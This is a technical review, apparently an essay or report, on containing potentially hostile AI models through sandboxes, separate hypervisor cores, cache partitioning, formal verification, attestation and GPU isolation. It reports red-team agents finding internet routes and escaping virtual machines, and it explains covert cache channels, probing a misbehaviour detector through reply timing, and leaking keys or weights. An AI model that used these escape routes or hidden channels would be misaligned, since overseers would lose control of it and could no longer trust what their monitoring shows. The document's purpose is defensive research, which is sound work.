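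Many customers can also share one domain. A large storage service might have millions of accounts under a single name. A rule that approves the name lets an agent send data to any of those accounts, including an attacker's, unless something looks inside each request to check which account it concerns. Airlock's supervisor could in principle do this, since it already examines requests to insert credentials, but someone would have to write and maintain a rule for each service.

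Misconfiguration is a simpler problem, because the network then allows connections to destinations that nobody approved. An operator can catch many of these errors by running a harmless program inside the sandbox before each evaluation and having it try to reach forbidden addresses. OpenAI has since added similar automated tests.

Guillotine would have given OpenAI a trustworthy record of the requests to the package service, and a good detector might have flagged them as unusual. Without such a detector, the hypervisor would have allowed them as ordinary requests to an approved address.

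### OpenAI's revised sandbox

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how OpenAI rebuilt its research systems on the assumption that an attacker may take over any single workload, service or machine. OpenAI previously ran each job in its own container, but now requires high-risk or untrusted code to run in sandboxes based on virtual machines. It also requires stronger isolation for software that could be compromised while processing a model's output. This is sensible because an inference engine or agent loop reads everything a hostile model writes.

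Two separate layers control network access, one at the sandbox and one in the cluster-wide infrastructure. Further controls are meant to stop a compromised workload or service from changing its own network limits. High-risk workloads are not allowed to reach the internet, directly or through another service, and can get web content only from a service that provides stored copies. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can still reach.

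That last measure may matter more than the second network layer. Two independent filters protect against a flaw or incorrect setting in one of them, but not against an escape through a service that both permit. A second filter around the old sandbox would not have prevented the incident if it had also approved the package service.

OpenAI had to revise the system again within weeks. On 20 September an agent in training got limited internet access because of a configuration error, and the company paused its frontier training. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados*, OpenAI then added blocks at two independent layers and narrowed the set of permitted lookups. Training resumed on 1 October.

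OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, a post of 23 October 2026, describes the strengthened controls. Models in frontier training no longer have live internet access. They practise browsing and searching in an "offline world" of saved web pages, and can communicate only with agents that OpenAI has authorised. This removes most of the difficult judgements about web requests, since a request to a saved page cannot affect a real website. The drawback is that the models train on an incomplete copy of the web that gradually goes out of date.

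Some connections remained because people have to run and monitor the experiments. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI kept connections for metrics, logging and authentication after the July incident, then had teams of its own agents attack the environment. The agents found vulnerabilities giving limited internet access in almost every one of these services. The services were unrelated to the models' tasks, and some of them monitored the models. This is the best evidence so far for treating each permitted destination as a possible way out. Guillotine handles the equivalent connections better, at least in theory, by linking the hypervisor to its control console over dedicated wiring that the model cores cannot reach.

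ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) also quotes a message from OpenAI stating that the attacking agents found no route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from its monitors. The two findings are compatible, and they suggest that the network restrictions alone would not have contained these agents and that monitoring helped. The test was also harsher than most real attempts would be, because OpenAI gave the agents source code and configuration details, as Diario TI reports. OpenAI has since patched the flaws and tightened the restrictions, although outside evaluators caution that they have not verified every fix.

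The attacking agents also escaped from some of the virtual machines, so requiring virtual machines was not enough. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes containment as a combination of restricted sandboxes, virtual machines and a perimeter that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet, and concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. OpenAI now has its strongest models attack the system continuously. The models' goals include communicating with agents they are supposed to be isolated from, and in the tests that followed the September pause they did this through the processor's cache. No check on inputs and outputs could have stopped them, because the agents never had to request access to a device.

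## Separating memory and processor state

OpenAI's agents used the processor's cache to communicate, even though no program can read it directly. A hypervisor therefore has to control what a guest's instructions can access and limit what the guest can infer from how long those instructions take.

A program's instructions can read and write memory and registers, which are small stores inside the processor for values in use. Computer architects call these the architectural state. Page tables control access to memory, and the processor saves and replaces the registers when it switches between guest and hypervisor. *Time Protection* (Ge, Yarom and colleagues, 2018) considers this half of the isolation problem solved, because seL4, a small operating-system kernel, has machine-checked proofs that it keeps programs' memory apart.

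The processor also keeps microarchitectural state, which exists only to make programs run faster. Caches hold copies of recently used memory. Branch predictors record which way a program's branches have tended to go, so the processor can start early on the likely next step. This state affects how long a program takes but not its results, and a program with a clock can measure the difference in time.

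Suppose a hypervisor and a guest take turns on one processor core. The page tables stop the guest from reading the hypervisor's memory, but while the hypervisor runs, its data push some of the guest's data out of the cache. When the guest resumes, it reads the displaced data more slowly, and can use the pattern of slow reads to guess which parts of memory the hypervisor used.

Since 2018, researchers have also found many ways to recover the data itself. Processors begin executing instructions before determining whether the program needs them, and discard the results if it doesn't. Traces of the discarded work can remain in the hidden state. Attacks that exploit these traces are called transient-execution attacks, and the best known are Spectre and Meltdown.

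### Side channels and covert channels

A side channel leaks information to an attacker through the normal operation of a victim, which Ge and colleagues describe as an unwitting sender. A covert channel, in the strict sense, needs a sender and a receiver who cooperate, using a mechanism that wasn't designed for communication. The same hardware can serve as either kind of channel.

Ge and colleagues demonstrated a side channel by running a decryption program on one core and a spy program on another. The spy program could not read the key, but it could detect when the decryption program performed a particular arithmetic step, and the time between these steps revealed the key's ones and zeros.

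They also built a covert channel between two programs that took turns on a core under seL4. The sender chose which requests to make to the kernel, and the receiver worked out the choice from changes in the cache. The two programs shared no memory of their own and used different parts of the cache, but the channel still carried 395 bits per second because both programs used the same kernel code.

A programmer can protect a key against many side channels by writing encryption code that takes the same time for every key. This doesn't work against a covert channel, because the sender is hostile and will choose whatever leaks fastest, so the hypervisor has to close covert channels without help from the programs it runs.

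A model uses a side channel when it times the cache to learn about its hypervisor, and a covert channel when it exchanges signals with another copy of itself. Mickens and colleagues describe an unusual case where one model is both sender and receiver. It hides information in the processor's hidden state and retrieves it later, so a hypervisor that inspected or edited only the model's memory would miss it.

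Closing these channels does not stop a model from sending hidden messages by permitted routes. Ge and colleagues think covert channels between virtual machines in a public cloud are impossible to prevent, because the machines can all contact the outside world. A model that answers users can also contact the outside world. However, the hypervisor can record a message hidden in an answer, whereas a message sent through a cache leaves no record.

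### Guillotine's separate cores

Guillotine removes most of the shared hidden state by giving the hypervisor its own hardware. The model cores connect to one set of caches and main memory and the hypervisor cores to another, with no wires from the model cores to the hypervisor's memory. After start-up, a model core runs only the model's code, so the hypervisor's work cannot displace anything in the model core's own caches or train its branch predictor.

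The hypervisor cores control the model cores over dedicated wires that the model cores cannot use. They can pause a model core, read and change its registers, run it one instruction at a time, stop it when it reaches a chosen piece of code or memory, or cut its power. Another private connection lets them read and write the model's memory while the model core is halted. The model cores cannot control the hypervisor cores in return, but the model still influences what the hypervisor reads, so the software that inspects a halted model has to treat everything it finds as hostile input.

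A hypervisor core can also clear all the hidden state on a model core, deleting any message a model has left there. This is difficult on ordinary processors. The Intel chip that Ge and colleagues tested had no instruction for clearing only the small caches closest to the core, so they had to push the old contents out by loading other data. One channel stayed partly open, probably because of the prefetcher, a unit that predicts which data a program will need next.

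Guillotine's processors would need an instruction that clears everything. Wistoff, Heiser and Benini (*fence.t.s*, 2024) tested such an instruction on a fast RISC-V core. It closed the channels they measured through the caches closest to the core and through its record of past branches. This result makes this part of Guillotine look achievable, although they tested only one design and seL4 had to divide up the larger cache separately.

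Separate hardware makes several parts of a normal hypervisor unnecessary:

- The second stage of address translation can go, because a model core has no physical route to the hypervisor's memory.
- The processor needs no special hypervisor mode, because a model core has no instruction that could affect the hypervisor and would need to trap.
- The hypervisor does not have to imitate interrupts and exceptions, because software on the model core handles its own.
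- The hypervisor needs no complicated scheduler for sharing a core between guests, because a model keeps the cores it receives.

All of this reduces the code that an operator has to trust. However, the second stage of translation normally also isolates guests from each other, and Mickens and colleagues do not describe another way to do this. They let a model manage its memory freely, so two models attached to the same main memory might be able to read each other's data. The simplest remedy is to run one model per machine. This should waste little hardware for the largest models, which fill at least one machine anyway.

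### The lock on executable pages

Guillotine's hypervisor enforces the ban on new or altered executable pages by locking each model core's memory management unit, which applies the page tables. The unit records where the permitted code starts and ends, and rejects any page-table entry that would make memory outside that range executable. Apple uses a similar mechanism to protect its kernels, and Mickens and colleagues expect it to be cheap to build. The hypervisor cores lock themselves in the same way after loading their own software.

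If a model used a bug to take over part of the inference engine and wrote a program into memory, the processor would not run it, because the program would be in a data page. An attacker might still be able to run the existing code in an order its programmers never intended, a common way around similar protections on ordinary computers.

The lock does not stop interpreted code, because the processor executes only the interpreter's own instructions, which lie inside the permitted range. To close this gap, an operator would have to remove every general-purpose interpreter from the model cores and use an engine compiled in advance. The lock would force part of this change, because it blocks just-in-time compilers, which many machine-learning tools use to generate machine code while a program runs.

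The weights need a separate defence, since the lock covers only code. For a deployed model with fixed weights, the hardware could mark a second range of memory as read-only. The hypervisor could also pause the model periodically and compare the weights with a stored fingerprint. Both would be modest additions to Guillotine, but they would cover only main memory, and a running model keeps most of its weights in GPU memory.

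Locking the weights is worthwhile because it takes few resources and blocks an obvious attack on the engine. It is a weak defence against self-improvement, though, because a model could still improve by saving notes or writing better tools for itself.

### Patching flaws one at a time

Nobody makes Guillotine's processors, so operators today have to protect the hidden state on ordinary ones. They usually wait until somebody discloses a flaw and then install a patch.

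In *Quarantine* (2023), Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues reviewed the 27 transient-execution attacks then known against Intel processors, along with Linux's defences. On their test server, the default patches in Ubuntu Linux almost doubled the average time for a set of small kernel operations, and the simplest request to the kernel took eight times as long. Most programs would slow down less because they spend only part of their time in the kernel, and newer processors need fewer of these software patches. The default patches gave only partial protection against some of the attacks. Linux leaves the stronger measures off because of the slowdown they cause, and later attacks broke several patches that experts had considered complete.

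Leaks across the virtual machine boundary still occur. Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues used old vulnerabilities to leak data from public clouds in *Rain* (2026). Until then, many people assumed that such attacks were impractical in a real cloud, where other customers' activity creates noise and an attacker knows little about the host. The age of the flaws is worrying because it means years of patching had not been enough. An operator holding a hostile model should expect both unknown flaws and known ones that patches don't fully fix.

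### Giving each guest whole cores

Most transient-execution attacks require the attacker and the victim to share a core, so a hypervisor can avoid them by never sharing a core with its guest. Cloud providers can already keep two customers on different cores. Separating the hypervisor from a guest is harder, because an ordinary processor switches to the hypervisor on the same core whenever the hypervisor must handle an operation for the guest.

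Quarantine, the system that Hertogh, Wiesinger and colleagues built, leaves a small piece of privileged code on the guest's core. This code passes each request through shared memory to a hypervisor on another core and waits for the answer. Quarantine also divides the last-level cache, which all the cores share. Quarantine stops 24 of the 27 attacks and slows the test operations by 11.2%, far less than the patches do. The change to Linux took 523 lines of code.

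The same researchers also tried to put an ordinary kernel and its processes on separate cores. After two person-years of work, their prototype could handle only a few dozen types of system call, and the simplest took about 18 times as long even with a core reserved to answer it. Virtual machines have a practical advantage over containers for this kind of separation, because a guest needs its hypervisor much less often than a process needs its kernel.

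Quarantine relies on the hypervisor to keep the cores separate. *Sharing is leaking* (Castes and Baumann, 2024) extends the idea to confidential virtual machines, whose owners don't trust the host. In its design, the processor's firmware enforces the separation by assigning each virtual processor to one physical core and running it only there. The firmware reserves that core for the guest, so neither the host's code nor another guest can run there until the guest terminates.

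Castes and Baumann listed more than 30 processor flaws disclosed since 2018 and found only two that anyone had shown to leak data across cores in a typical cloud. One was severe enough for the manufacturer to issue a warning. The other, NetSpectre, leaked fewer than 10 bits an hour. These findings are good evidence that the core is the right place for a boundary, although researchers have had less reason to look for leaks across cores while easier leaks remained to be found.

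The separation barely slows programs that mostly compute. In one comparison, a short request to another core took about 0.26 microseconds, while a switch into the firmware on the same core took at least 12.8 microseconds, mainly because of patches for transient-execution attacks. Network traffic slowed more, with throughput falling by 30–70% when the host emulated the network card. Castes and Baumann avoided most of that loss by letting the guest use part of a real network card directly, but Guillotine forbids such access, so a contained model would face the larger loss. That is probably acceptable for text, which needs very little bandwidth, but less so for large files.

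Guillotine goes further than either system by leaving no privileged hypervisor code on the model's core and by also separating the main memory. The most similar design is probably Zhou, Shan and colleagues' *Core slicing* (2023), which gives each cloud customer fixed cores and memory without a hypervisor underneath. Castes and Baumann note that it needs hardware changes, as Guillotine does.

### Time protection in seL4

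Sharing a core can also be safe if the kernel removes all traces of one program before it starts the next. Ge and colleagues call this time protection, by analogy with memory protection, and built it into seL4.

When seL4 switches between two isolated programs, it clears the core's own caches and predictors. Clearing takes longer when there are more changes to save, and this delay could leak information, so the kernel waits until a fixed time has passed before starting the next program. Each program also gets its own copy of the kernel, which closes the 395-bit-per-second channel described above. One program's interrupts cannot go off while the other is running.

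The larger caches would take too long to clear, so seL4 divides them. A page's position in main memory determines which part of the cache its data can occupy, and engineers call these parts colours. A cache of size S has S/(wP) colours, where P is the page size and w is the number of places in the cache that can hold a given piece of data. The Intel chip's second-level cache held 256 kilobytes and had eight places for each piece of data, so with 4-kilobyte pages it had 256/(8 × 4) = 8 colours. The kernel can give two programs four colours each, so that neither can displace the other's data.

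Ge and colleagues tested the result by estimating how many bits a receiver could learn from each signal. On the Intel chip, the estimate for the closest data cache fell from 4 bits to 0.0006, which was indistinguishable from noise. The estimate for the second-level cache fell from 2.7 bits to 0.05, which could still be distinguished from noise. Dividing the caches slowed most of the test programs by less than 2%.

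Time protection therefore adds little overhead, but it depends on what the processor allows the kernel to clear. *Time Protection*, the project page of Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind this work, concludes that complete protection is not possible on present hardware. Proof is also some way off. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, reports that the original plan for verifying it in seL4 broke hundreds of existing proofs, so the group had to rethink its approach.

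The method has another limit that matters for AI. Two programs running at the same time on different cores can signal to each other through the memory bus, their shared connection to main memory. Ge and colleagues thought current hardware probably could not prevent this, so they allow only one isolated program to run at a time when the sender is hostile. Whole-core isolation has the same weakness, because cooperating guests on separate cores still share the bus.

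On existing hardware, the best arrangement for a large model is probably to give it its own machine, run the hypervisor on separate cores, and partition the last-level cache. The model then shares no processor or memory bus with other models, and the remaining sharing is mainly between the model and the hypervisor. Time protection suits small tool sandboxes better, since an operator may need hundreds of them and cannot give each one a machine.

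### How much a slow leak matters

Some channels will remain despite any of these defences, and the damage a slow one can do depends on the size of the secret. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. At 1 megabit per second, leaking the weights would take about 185 days, while leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about a quarter of a millisecond.

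Most measured channels between isolated programs are much slower than that. *Osiris* (2021) reported 95.2 bits per second between two virtual machines on an Amazon cloud server while a third created realistic noise. The table applies the same arithmetic to this and other channels, ignoring the time needed to correct errors.

| Channel | Bits per second | Time for a 256-bit key | Time for 2 terabytes |
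|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative fast channel | 1,000,000 | 0.26 milliseconds | 185 days |
| Shared kernel code (Ge and colleagues) | 395 | 0.65 seconds | 1,300 years |
| Two virtual machines in a cloud (*Osiris*) | 95.2 | 2.7 seconds | 5,300 years |
| Separate kernel copies, after time protection (Ge and colleagues) | about 0.3 | 14 minutes | 1.7 million years |
| NetSpectre, as Castes and Baumann report it | under 0.003 | over a day | over 180 million years |

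Limiting bandwidth therefore does little to protect small secrets, though it works well for large ones. Ge and colleagues describe the remaining 0.3 bits per second as closed or negligible, which is reasonable for most purposes, but a program could in principle leak a 128-bit key at that rate in about seven minutes.

If the leaked key opened the storage system that holds the weights, an accomplice could copy them over an ordinary network connection, and the 185 days would no longer matter. The safest course is to keep such keys off any machine that runs the model. Details about the hypervisor that would be useful to a model, such as a version number or the location of some code in memory, are about as small as a key, but the hypervisor cannot keep them elsewhere.

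### Channels that remain

Even with separate cores and memory, a model in Guillotine still sends requests to the hypervisor and can measure how long the replies take. Suppose the misbehaviour detector takes 2 milliseconds to check an ordinary request and 40 to check a suspicious one. By trying many requests, a model could learn what the detector flags as suspicious. The hypervisor could hold every reply for 40 milliseconds, but that would make ordinary requests as slow as suspicious ones. A compromise is to round each delay up to one of a few fixed values. With four values, the delay of one reply can reveal at most two bits.

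A model can also leak information through timing. An accomplice watching the network can read a message in the gaps between the model's requests, even if the requests are encrypted and the hypervisor has approved their content. *Hardening Confidential Federated Compute against Side-channel Attacks* (2026) studies what an observer can learn about confidential virtual machines from the length of their encrypted messages and their memory use. It offers defences for both, but lists message timing as open research.

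Several other channels would need attention:

- If several models share a hypervisor core, a busy model delays replies to the others, and they could use the delays to signal. Castes and Baumann saw similar congestion on their host core, which made a database's slowest replies up to 20% later. A separate hypervisor core for each model would prevent this.
- Models that share a GPU, disk or network card can affect each other's speed in the same way.
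- Processors have performance counters, which help programmers find slow code by counting events such as cache misses. Abdollahi and colleagues name them among the channels that Airlock leaves open.
- Power use and electromagnetic emissions vary with the work a processor is doing. Castes and Baumann exclude both from their design, and these channels can sometimes cross an air gap.
- Logs and other one-way messages can leak backwards, because the sender may notice how long the receiver takes to accept them. Sison describes new seL4 mechanisms that are meant to make such messages truly one-way, but the group has yet to prove that they do.

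## Code that must be trusted: size, proof and attestation

Separate cores do not protect a hypervisor against errors in its own code. Guillotine's hypervisor must read every request the model makes, and a mistake in the code that reads them could let a carefully built request take control of the hypervisor. The trusted computing base is all the components whose failure or compromise would break the isolation. In Guillotine, these are the software hypervisor, the special processors, the physical safeguards and the misbehaviour detector.

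### Small code and a large detector

The usual argument for a small trusted base is that more code contains more errors. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. KVM, the hypervisor in Linux, has more than two million lines including the kernel, which implies at least 2,000 bugs. A hypervisor of 10,000 lines would have 10 to 30, and a determined team might find them all.

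Mickens and colleagues keep their hypervisor simple for this reason, and want its developers to prove it correct. However, they also make the detector part of the software hypervisor. A detector that can judge the text and code of a very capable model would probably be a machine-learning model too, and would need an inference engine, perhaps GPU drivers, and billions of weights that nobody can check by reading them. Nobody knows how to define "dangerous behaviour" precisely enough to prove that a program recognises it. The detector is therefore likely to be the largest part of the trusted base and the hardest to prove anything about, which undermines the argument that the trusted base is small enough to trust.

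It would be better to run the detector outside the hypervisor's core, in a separate compartment. The core could send it copies of the model's requests and accept only a few replies, such as "allow", "block" and "raise the alarm". A model that took over the detector could still get harmful requests approved, but it could not use the detector to rewrite the hypervisor's memory or grant itself a new port. However, some detectors are meant to edit a model's output or its internal calculations, and those would need wider powers.

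### What it means to verify a hypervisor

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on all inputs, whereas testing checks it on only some. Developers write the specification, which defines what the program should do, in a logical language. They also write a mathematical model of the processor and the programming language. They then prove that the program meets the specification, and software called a proof assistant checks every step.

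The basic property is functional correctness, which means that the program does what its specification requires. For each operation, the specification states what must be true beforehand and what will be true afterwards. *VeriSMo* (Zhou, Anjali and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should return a random encryption key but always returns 123. The function is incorrect, but it would pass a check for crashes and access to the wrong memory.

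A program can also be correct and insecure, if the specification itself permits a leak. Developers therefore prove two further properties. Integrity means that no other guest can change a guest's private data. Confidentiality means that no one without permission can learn those data, and the standard way to make this precise is called noninterference. Write s ~ t if an observer cannot tell two states of the machine, s and t, apart. Every step the machine takes must then satisfy the condition:

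if s ~ t, then step(s) ~ step(t)

Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains this with two small machines, each with one public and one private register. Suppose both public registers hold 0, while the private registers hold 0 and 1. An observer who sees only the public registers cannot tell the machines apart. Both machines then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private one holds 1. The public registers now differ, so the observer can work out the private values. The program fails the condition that machines the observer cannot tell apart must remain so after each step. If every possible step meets this condition, no sequence of steps, however long, can leak private data.

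Real hypervisors cannot fully meet this condition because guests send some data out on purpose. The proofs therefore exempt a list of permitted releases and show that nothing else gets out.

### Three verified systems

The table compares the three most relevant projects. The seL4 figures come from Heiser, who leads the group that created seL4. The SeKVM figures come from *A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor*, by Li, Li and colleagues.

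| | seL4 | SeKVM | Nitro Isolation Engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 2009 (first proof) | 2021 | Announced December 2025, in service 2026 |
| Verified code | 8,500 lines of C | 3,800 lines of C and assembly | Not given in Amazon's announcements |
| Specifications and proofs | 200,000 lines at first, now well over a million | 32,700 lines | About 330,000 lines |
| Effort | 11 person-years for functional correctness | 2 person-years, plus 1 to restructure KVM | Not given in Amazon's announcements |
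| Properties | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality, availability | Functional correctness of the core; integrity and confidentiality of guests' data | Functional correctness, memory safety, no runtime errors; integrity and confidentiality of guests' data |
| Taken on trust | Hardware, assembly code, start-up code, devices with direct memory access | Hardware model, compiler, proof assistant | Hardware, Rust compiler |

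seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel that leaves drivers, file systems and almost everything else to ordinary programs. Its developers kept it small partly because, according to Heiser, the effort of verification grows with the square of the size of the specification. A specification of size n needs effort proportional to n². If developers could split it into k independent parts, the effort would fall to k(n/k)² = n²/k, but the parts of a minimal kernel depend on each other too closely for that. By this rule, a specification ten times the size of seL4's would take about 1,100 person-years.

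The version of seL4 with the full security proofs could not host virtual machines until 2026, when the verification company Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for 64-bit Arm processors, according to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*. Barry (2026), who works at Proofcraft, explains that the proof had to cover virtual processors, whose contents can stay in the physical registers after the kernel switches to another program. The proofs still apply only to seL4 running on a single processor core. Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* lists proofs that the compiled program matches the C source for ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V but not for 64-bit Arm, so users of the 64-bit Arm version must also trust the compiler.

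SeKVM shows that it is possible to add a proof to a hypervisor already in wide use. Li and colleagues moved the code that controls the guests' memory and registers into a small core. The rest of KVM, including the host's Linux kernel, runs with fewer privileges, and the proof holds even if this code is malicious. Bugs in its more than two million lines therefore cannot expose one guest's data to another.

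The work also shows why functional correctness is not enough. The noninterference proofs exposed most of the bugs that Li and colleagues found in their own code. In one case, the core gave a guest a 2-megabyte block of memory after checking the ownership of only the first of its 512 pages. The proofs also had to rule out momentary errors. For example, a function might give a guest access to the wrong page and correct the page-table entry a moment later. Earlier proof methods would have accepted this function because its final result is right, but a guest running on another processor core could read the wrong page before the correction. Li and colleagues' method records every intermediate change visible to other processor cores.

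Amazon used a similar division for the Nitro Isolation Engine, which runs beneath its existing Nitro Hypervisor. The hypervisor still controls which virtual machines are created and when they run, but it must call the engine for any operation that touches a guest's data. Amazon wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust so that it could be verified. The engine is always on for customers using Amazon's Graviton5 machines, which makes it the first verified hypervisor component in a commercial cloud.

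Amazon has become more cautious in describing what it has proved about its Nitro Isolation Engine. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, announced about 260,000 lines of models and proofs and described the engine as correct for all operations. When the service opened to customers, Saidi wrote in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the verification covers the calls for starting, running and shutting down a virtual machine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues said at a theorem-proving conference in 2026 that the proofs did not yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices, which include GPUs and network cards. Amazon plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, but until they do, customers have to rely on the company's own account.

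The three projects suggest that verification has become easier. seL4 needed about 24 lines of proof for each line of code and SeKVM fewer than nine, although the two teams used different tools and proved somewhat different properties. A verified core for an AI hypervisor therefore looks feasible for a large AI company, if the core is no longer than several thousand lines.

### What the proofs leave out

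A proof applies to a model of the machine, and real hardware can differ from it. Heiser notes that the proofs no longer hold if the processor has a design error or if somebody makes it malfunction. Software can sometimes cause hardware to malfunction too. In the Rowhammer effect, a program accesses some memory cells so often that neighbouring cells change their contents.

Devices with direct memory access are a larger gap, and they also run their own firmware. seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* requires such devices to be absent or well behaved, which in practice means someone must also verify their drivers. An IOMMU could restrict the devices, but seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists no configuration that accounts for an IOMMU.

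The proofs do not cover timing channels either, because the mathematical models leave out how long an instruction takes. The confidentiality theorems therefore apply only to other channels. Amazon partly addresses this by design. According to AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, two customers never share a core or the caches closest to it.

The proofs also leave out some of the kernel's own code. In seL4 this includes about 340 lines of Arm assembly and 1,200 lines that run at start-up. In 2026 seL4's developers audited the code outside the proofs, along with unverified versions of the kernel, and had to fix security problems, a number of which Anthropic had reported. If the proofs work, the remaining errors should be in the unproved code, and a capable attacker would look there first.

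The seL4 Foundation's *Known caveats in the seL4 API and implementation* notes that seL4's security theorems also hold only if the system is configured correctly. The theorems don't restrict what a program does with access it is supposed to have. A verified hypervisor would therefore not have prevented OpenAI's package-service failure or Anthropic's configuration error. It might have stopped some of the virtual machine escapes in OpenAI's later tests, if the flaws were in code that the proof covered.

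### From cloud customers to an AI attacker

The proofs for SeKVM and the Nitro Isolation Engine are meant for cloud customers who want to keep their data private. A company that wants to contain a hostile AI has different needs, and only some of the reasoning applies to it.

A proof applies to every input, including those no human would think of, so what it covers does not depend on the attacker's skill. A test suite gives less reassurance against a cleverer attacker, who will try inputs the testers never considered. This difference is the best reason to use verified code against an AI that may be better than people at finding bugs.

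However, these proofs concern the safety of a guest's data, which is what a cloud customer wants, while an AI company wants to protect everyone else from the guest. In SeKVM, the unverified part of the system includes the Linux kernel that operates the network card. If a model took over that part through a bug in a virtual device, it would have a network connection, even though the other guests' data would stay private and the theorem would still be true. SeKVM's proof could support containment only if a separate, verified component controlled the network. Amazon's published theorems also concern guests' private data. Amazon handles networking on separate cards, which should help, but the theorems do not cover those cards.

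Cloud proofs also assume that the guest wants to keep its secrets. Li and colleagues, for example, assume that virtual machines do not voluntarily reveal their own data. Their proof exempts the memory a guest chooses to share, the values it sends to emulated devices, and its requests to turn virtual processors on or off. An honest guest leaks nothing important through these exempted channels, but a hostile model could encode messages in any of them. An operator would have to reduce the number of exemptions and monitor the rest.

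A further assumption is that the system is sound to begin with, which is less certain if AI models helped to write it. Machine-checked proof is unusually useful here because the result of the check does not depend on who wrote the code or the proof. A model could still plant a weakness in the specification, so people would have to study that closely. In SeKVM, the top-level specification and the machine model take up 3,500 lines, nearly as many as the core they describe. Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL* reports that specifications account for much of the total length of Amazon's proof. Reading them is a lot of work, much of which requires specialists.

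Guillotine's design would make the software proof easier in some ways. Li and colleagues needed new methods to verify page tables that several cores use at once, but Guillotine's hypervisor keeps no page tables for its guests. The hypervisor could also run on a single dedicated core, which is closer to the version of seL4 that has proofs. But more of the isolation depends on the processor's wiring. Mickens and colleagues propose formal verification for the software but not for the processor, so assurance of the processor would rest on ordinary engineering checks.

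### Attestation

A proof is useful only if the machine runs the program that the developers verified. Attestation provides evidence of this, usually in the following steps:

1. Before the machine runs its first software, a trusted part of the hardware computes a hash of it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anybody alters the software.
2. Each piece of software computes a hash of the next piece before starting it. The hardware combines every new hash with the earlier ones into a running value, which later software can add to but not reset.
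3. A checker on another computer sends the machine a random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old answer.
4. The hardware signs the running value and the random number with a private key that ordinary software cannot read.
5. The checker verifies the signature, confirms the random number and compares the running value with the one for the approved version.
6. If everything matches, the checker sends the machine whatever it was withholding, such as an encryption key.

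In Guillotine, the control terminal uses attestation to check the processor and the hypervisor before it loads a model. Regulators could also send requests over the network to confirm that a model already in service is running on the required system. Cloud companies use attestation mainly to protect customers' secrets. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) describes it as a way to verify that only authorised code is running before a customer releases sensitive material to that code.

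Whoever checks an attestation has to compare the right measurements. Trail of Bits' *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), a security firm's guide to Amazon's isolated environments for sensitive data, advises customers to check three separate measurements of the software, not just the first. It warns that these hashes omit one section of the software image, which holds descriptive information. It also notes that Amazon is a central point of trust, because the evidence depends on Amazon's certificate. An AI company that built its own machines and held the signing keys would also be a central point of trust. Its attestations would do little to convince an outsider who suspected the company or feared that a model had obtained the keys.

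Attestation shows which software a machine loaded, but its main limit is that it cannot show whether that software is still in control. If a model exploits a bug to take over a hypervisor that started correctly, the hashes from start-up stay the same, so the machine can still produce a valid report. Guillotine's lock on executable pages reduces the danger by preventing an attacker from adding machine code to the hypervisor after it loads, but the attacker could still alter the hypervisor's data, such as the record of which ports a model may use. Restarting the hypervisor regularly would remove changes that exist only in memory, but would not fix the bug.

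Attestation also does not assess the software's quality. A version with a serious flaw passes the check as long as it is the version the checker expects. Attestation and proof therefore work best together, since the proof shows that a particular version is sound and the hash confirms that the machine loaded it. Most of these proofs concern the source code, but the hash identifies the compiled program, so someone also has to show that the program was compiled from that source.

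### Tamper-evident hardware

A hash of the software would not reveal an extra cable or a chip attached to the memory bus. Guillotine relies on tamper-evident processors and inspectors to catch these. Mickens and colleagues cite techniques such as protective covers around the hardware, and sensors that measure a chip's electrical impedance, which can change when someone alters the surrounding circuits. The inspections would follow the model of audits for nuclear weapons treaties and for companies that issue website certificates.

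Inspections can detect changes made after a machine was installed, but they are much less useful for checking how the factory made its processors. Guillotine's isolation requires that certain wires between the model cores and the hypervisor's memory do not exist. Such wires would be microscopic and inside a chip with billions of transistors, so an inspector looking at seals and cables could not see them. The operator would have to trust the manufacturer or pay a laboratory to take sample chips apart.

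## Isolating the GPUs that run the model

Most of a large model's arithmetic happens on GPUs. A GPU is almost a second computer inside the first, with its own memory, page tables, and small management processors that run their own firmware. The hypervisor's page tables limit what the CPU cores can reach, but they have no effect inside the GPU.

*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how NVIDIA's cards divide up control. GPU programs, which do the arithmetic, have the least privilege. The driver, which runs in an operating system's kernel on the CPU, allocates the GPU's memory, fills in its page tables and submits work to it. Firmware on the card starts and configures the device. Anyone who controls the driver controls nearly everything on the card, so the safety of a GPU setup depends largely on which side of the isolation boundary the driver is on.

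### Three ways to give a guest a GPU

Passthrough gives one guest a whole GPU. The guest runs the driver, writes to the card's registers and sends commands to its firmware, while the hypervisor sets up the IOMMU and then mostly doesn't intervene. A driver bug matters little here, because exploiting it gives an attacker control of only the guest's own kernel. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes an experiment that held hostile AI agents in KVM virtual machines with passthrough GPUs. The paper says passthrough weakens the boundary and reports that cloud providers avoid it for untrusted workloads. That seems too sweeping, since NVIDIA's guide for servers with linked GPUs recommends a mode that passes GPUs through to guests it treats as untrusted.

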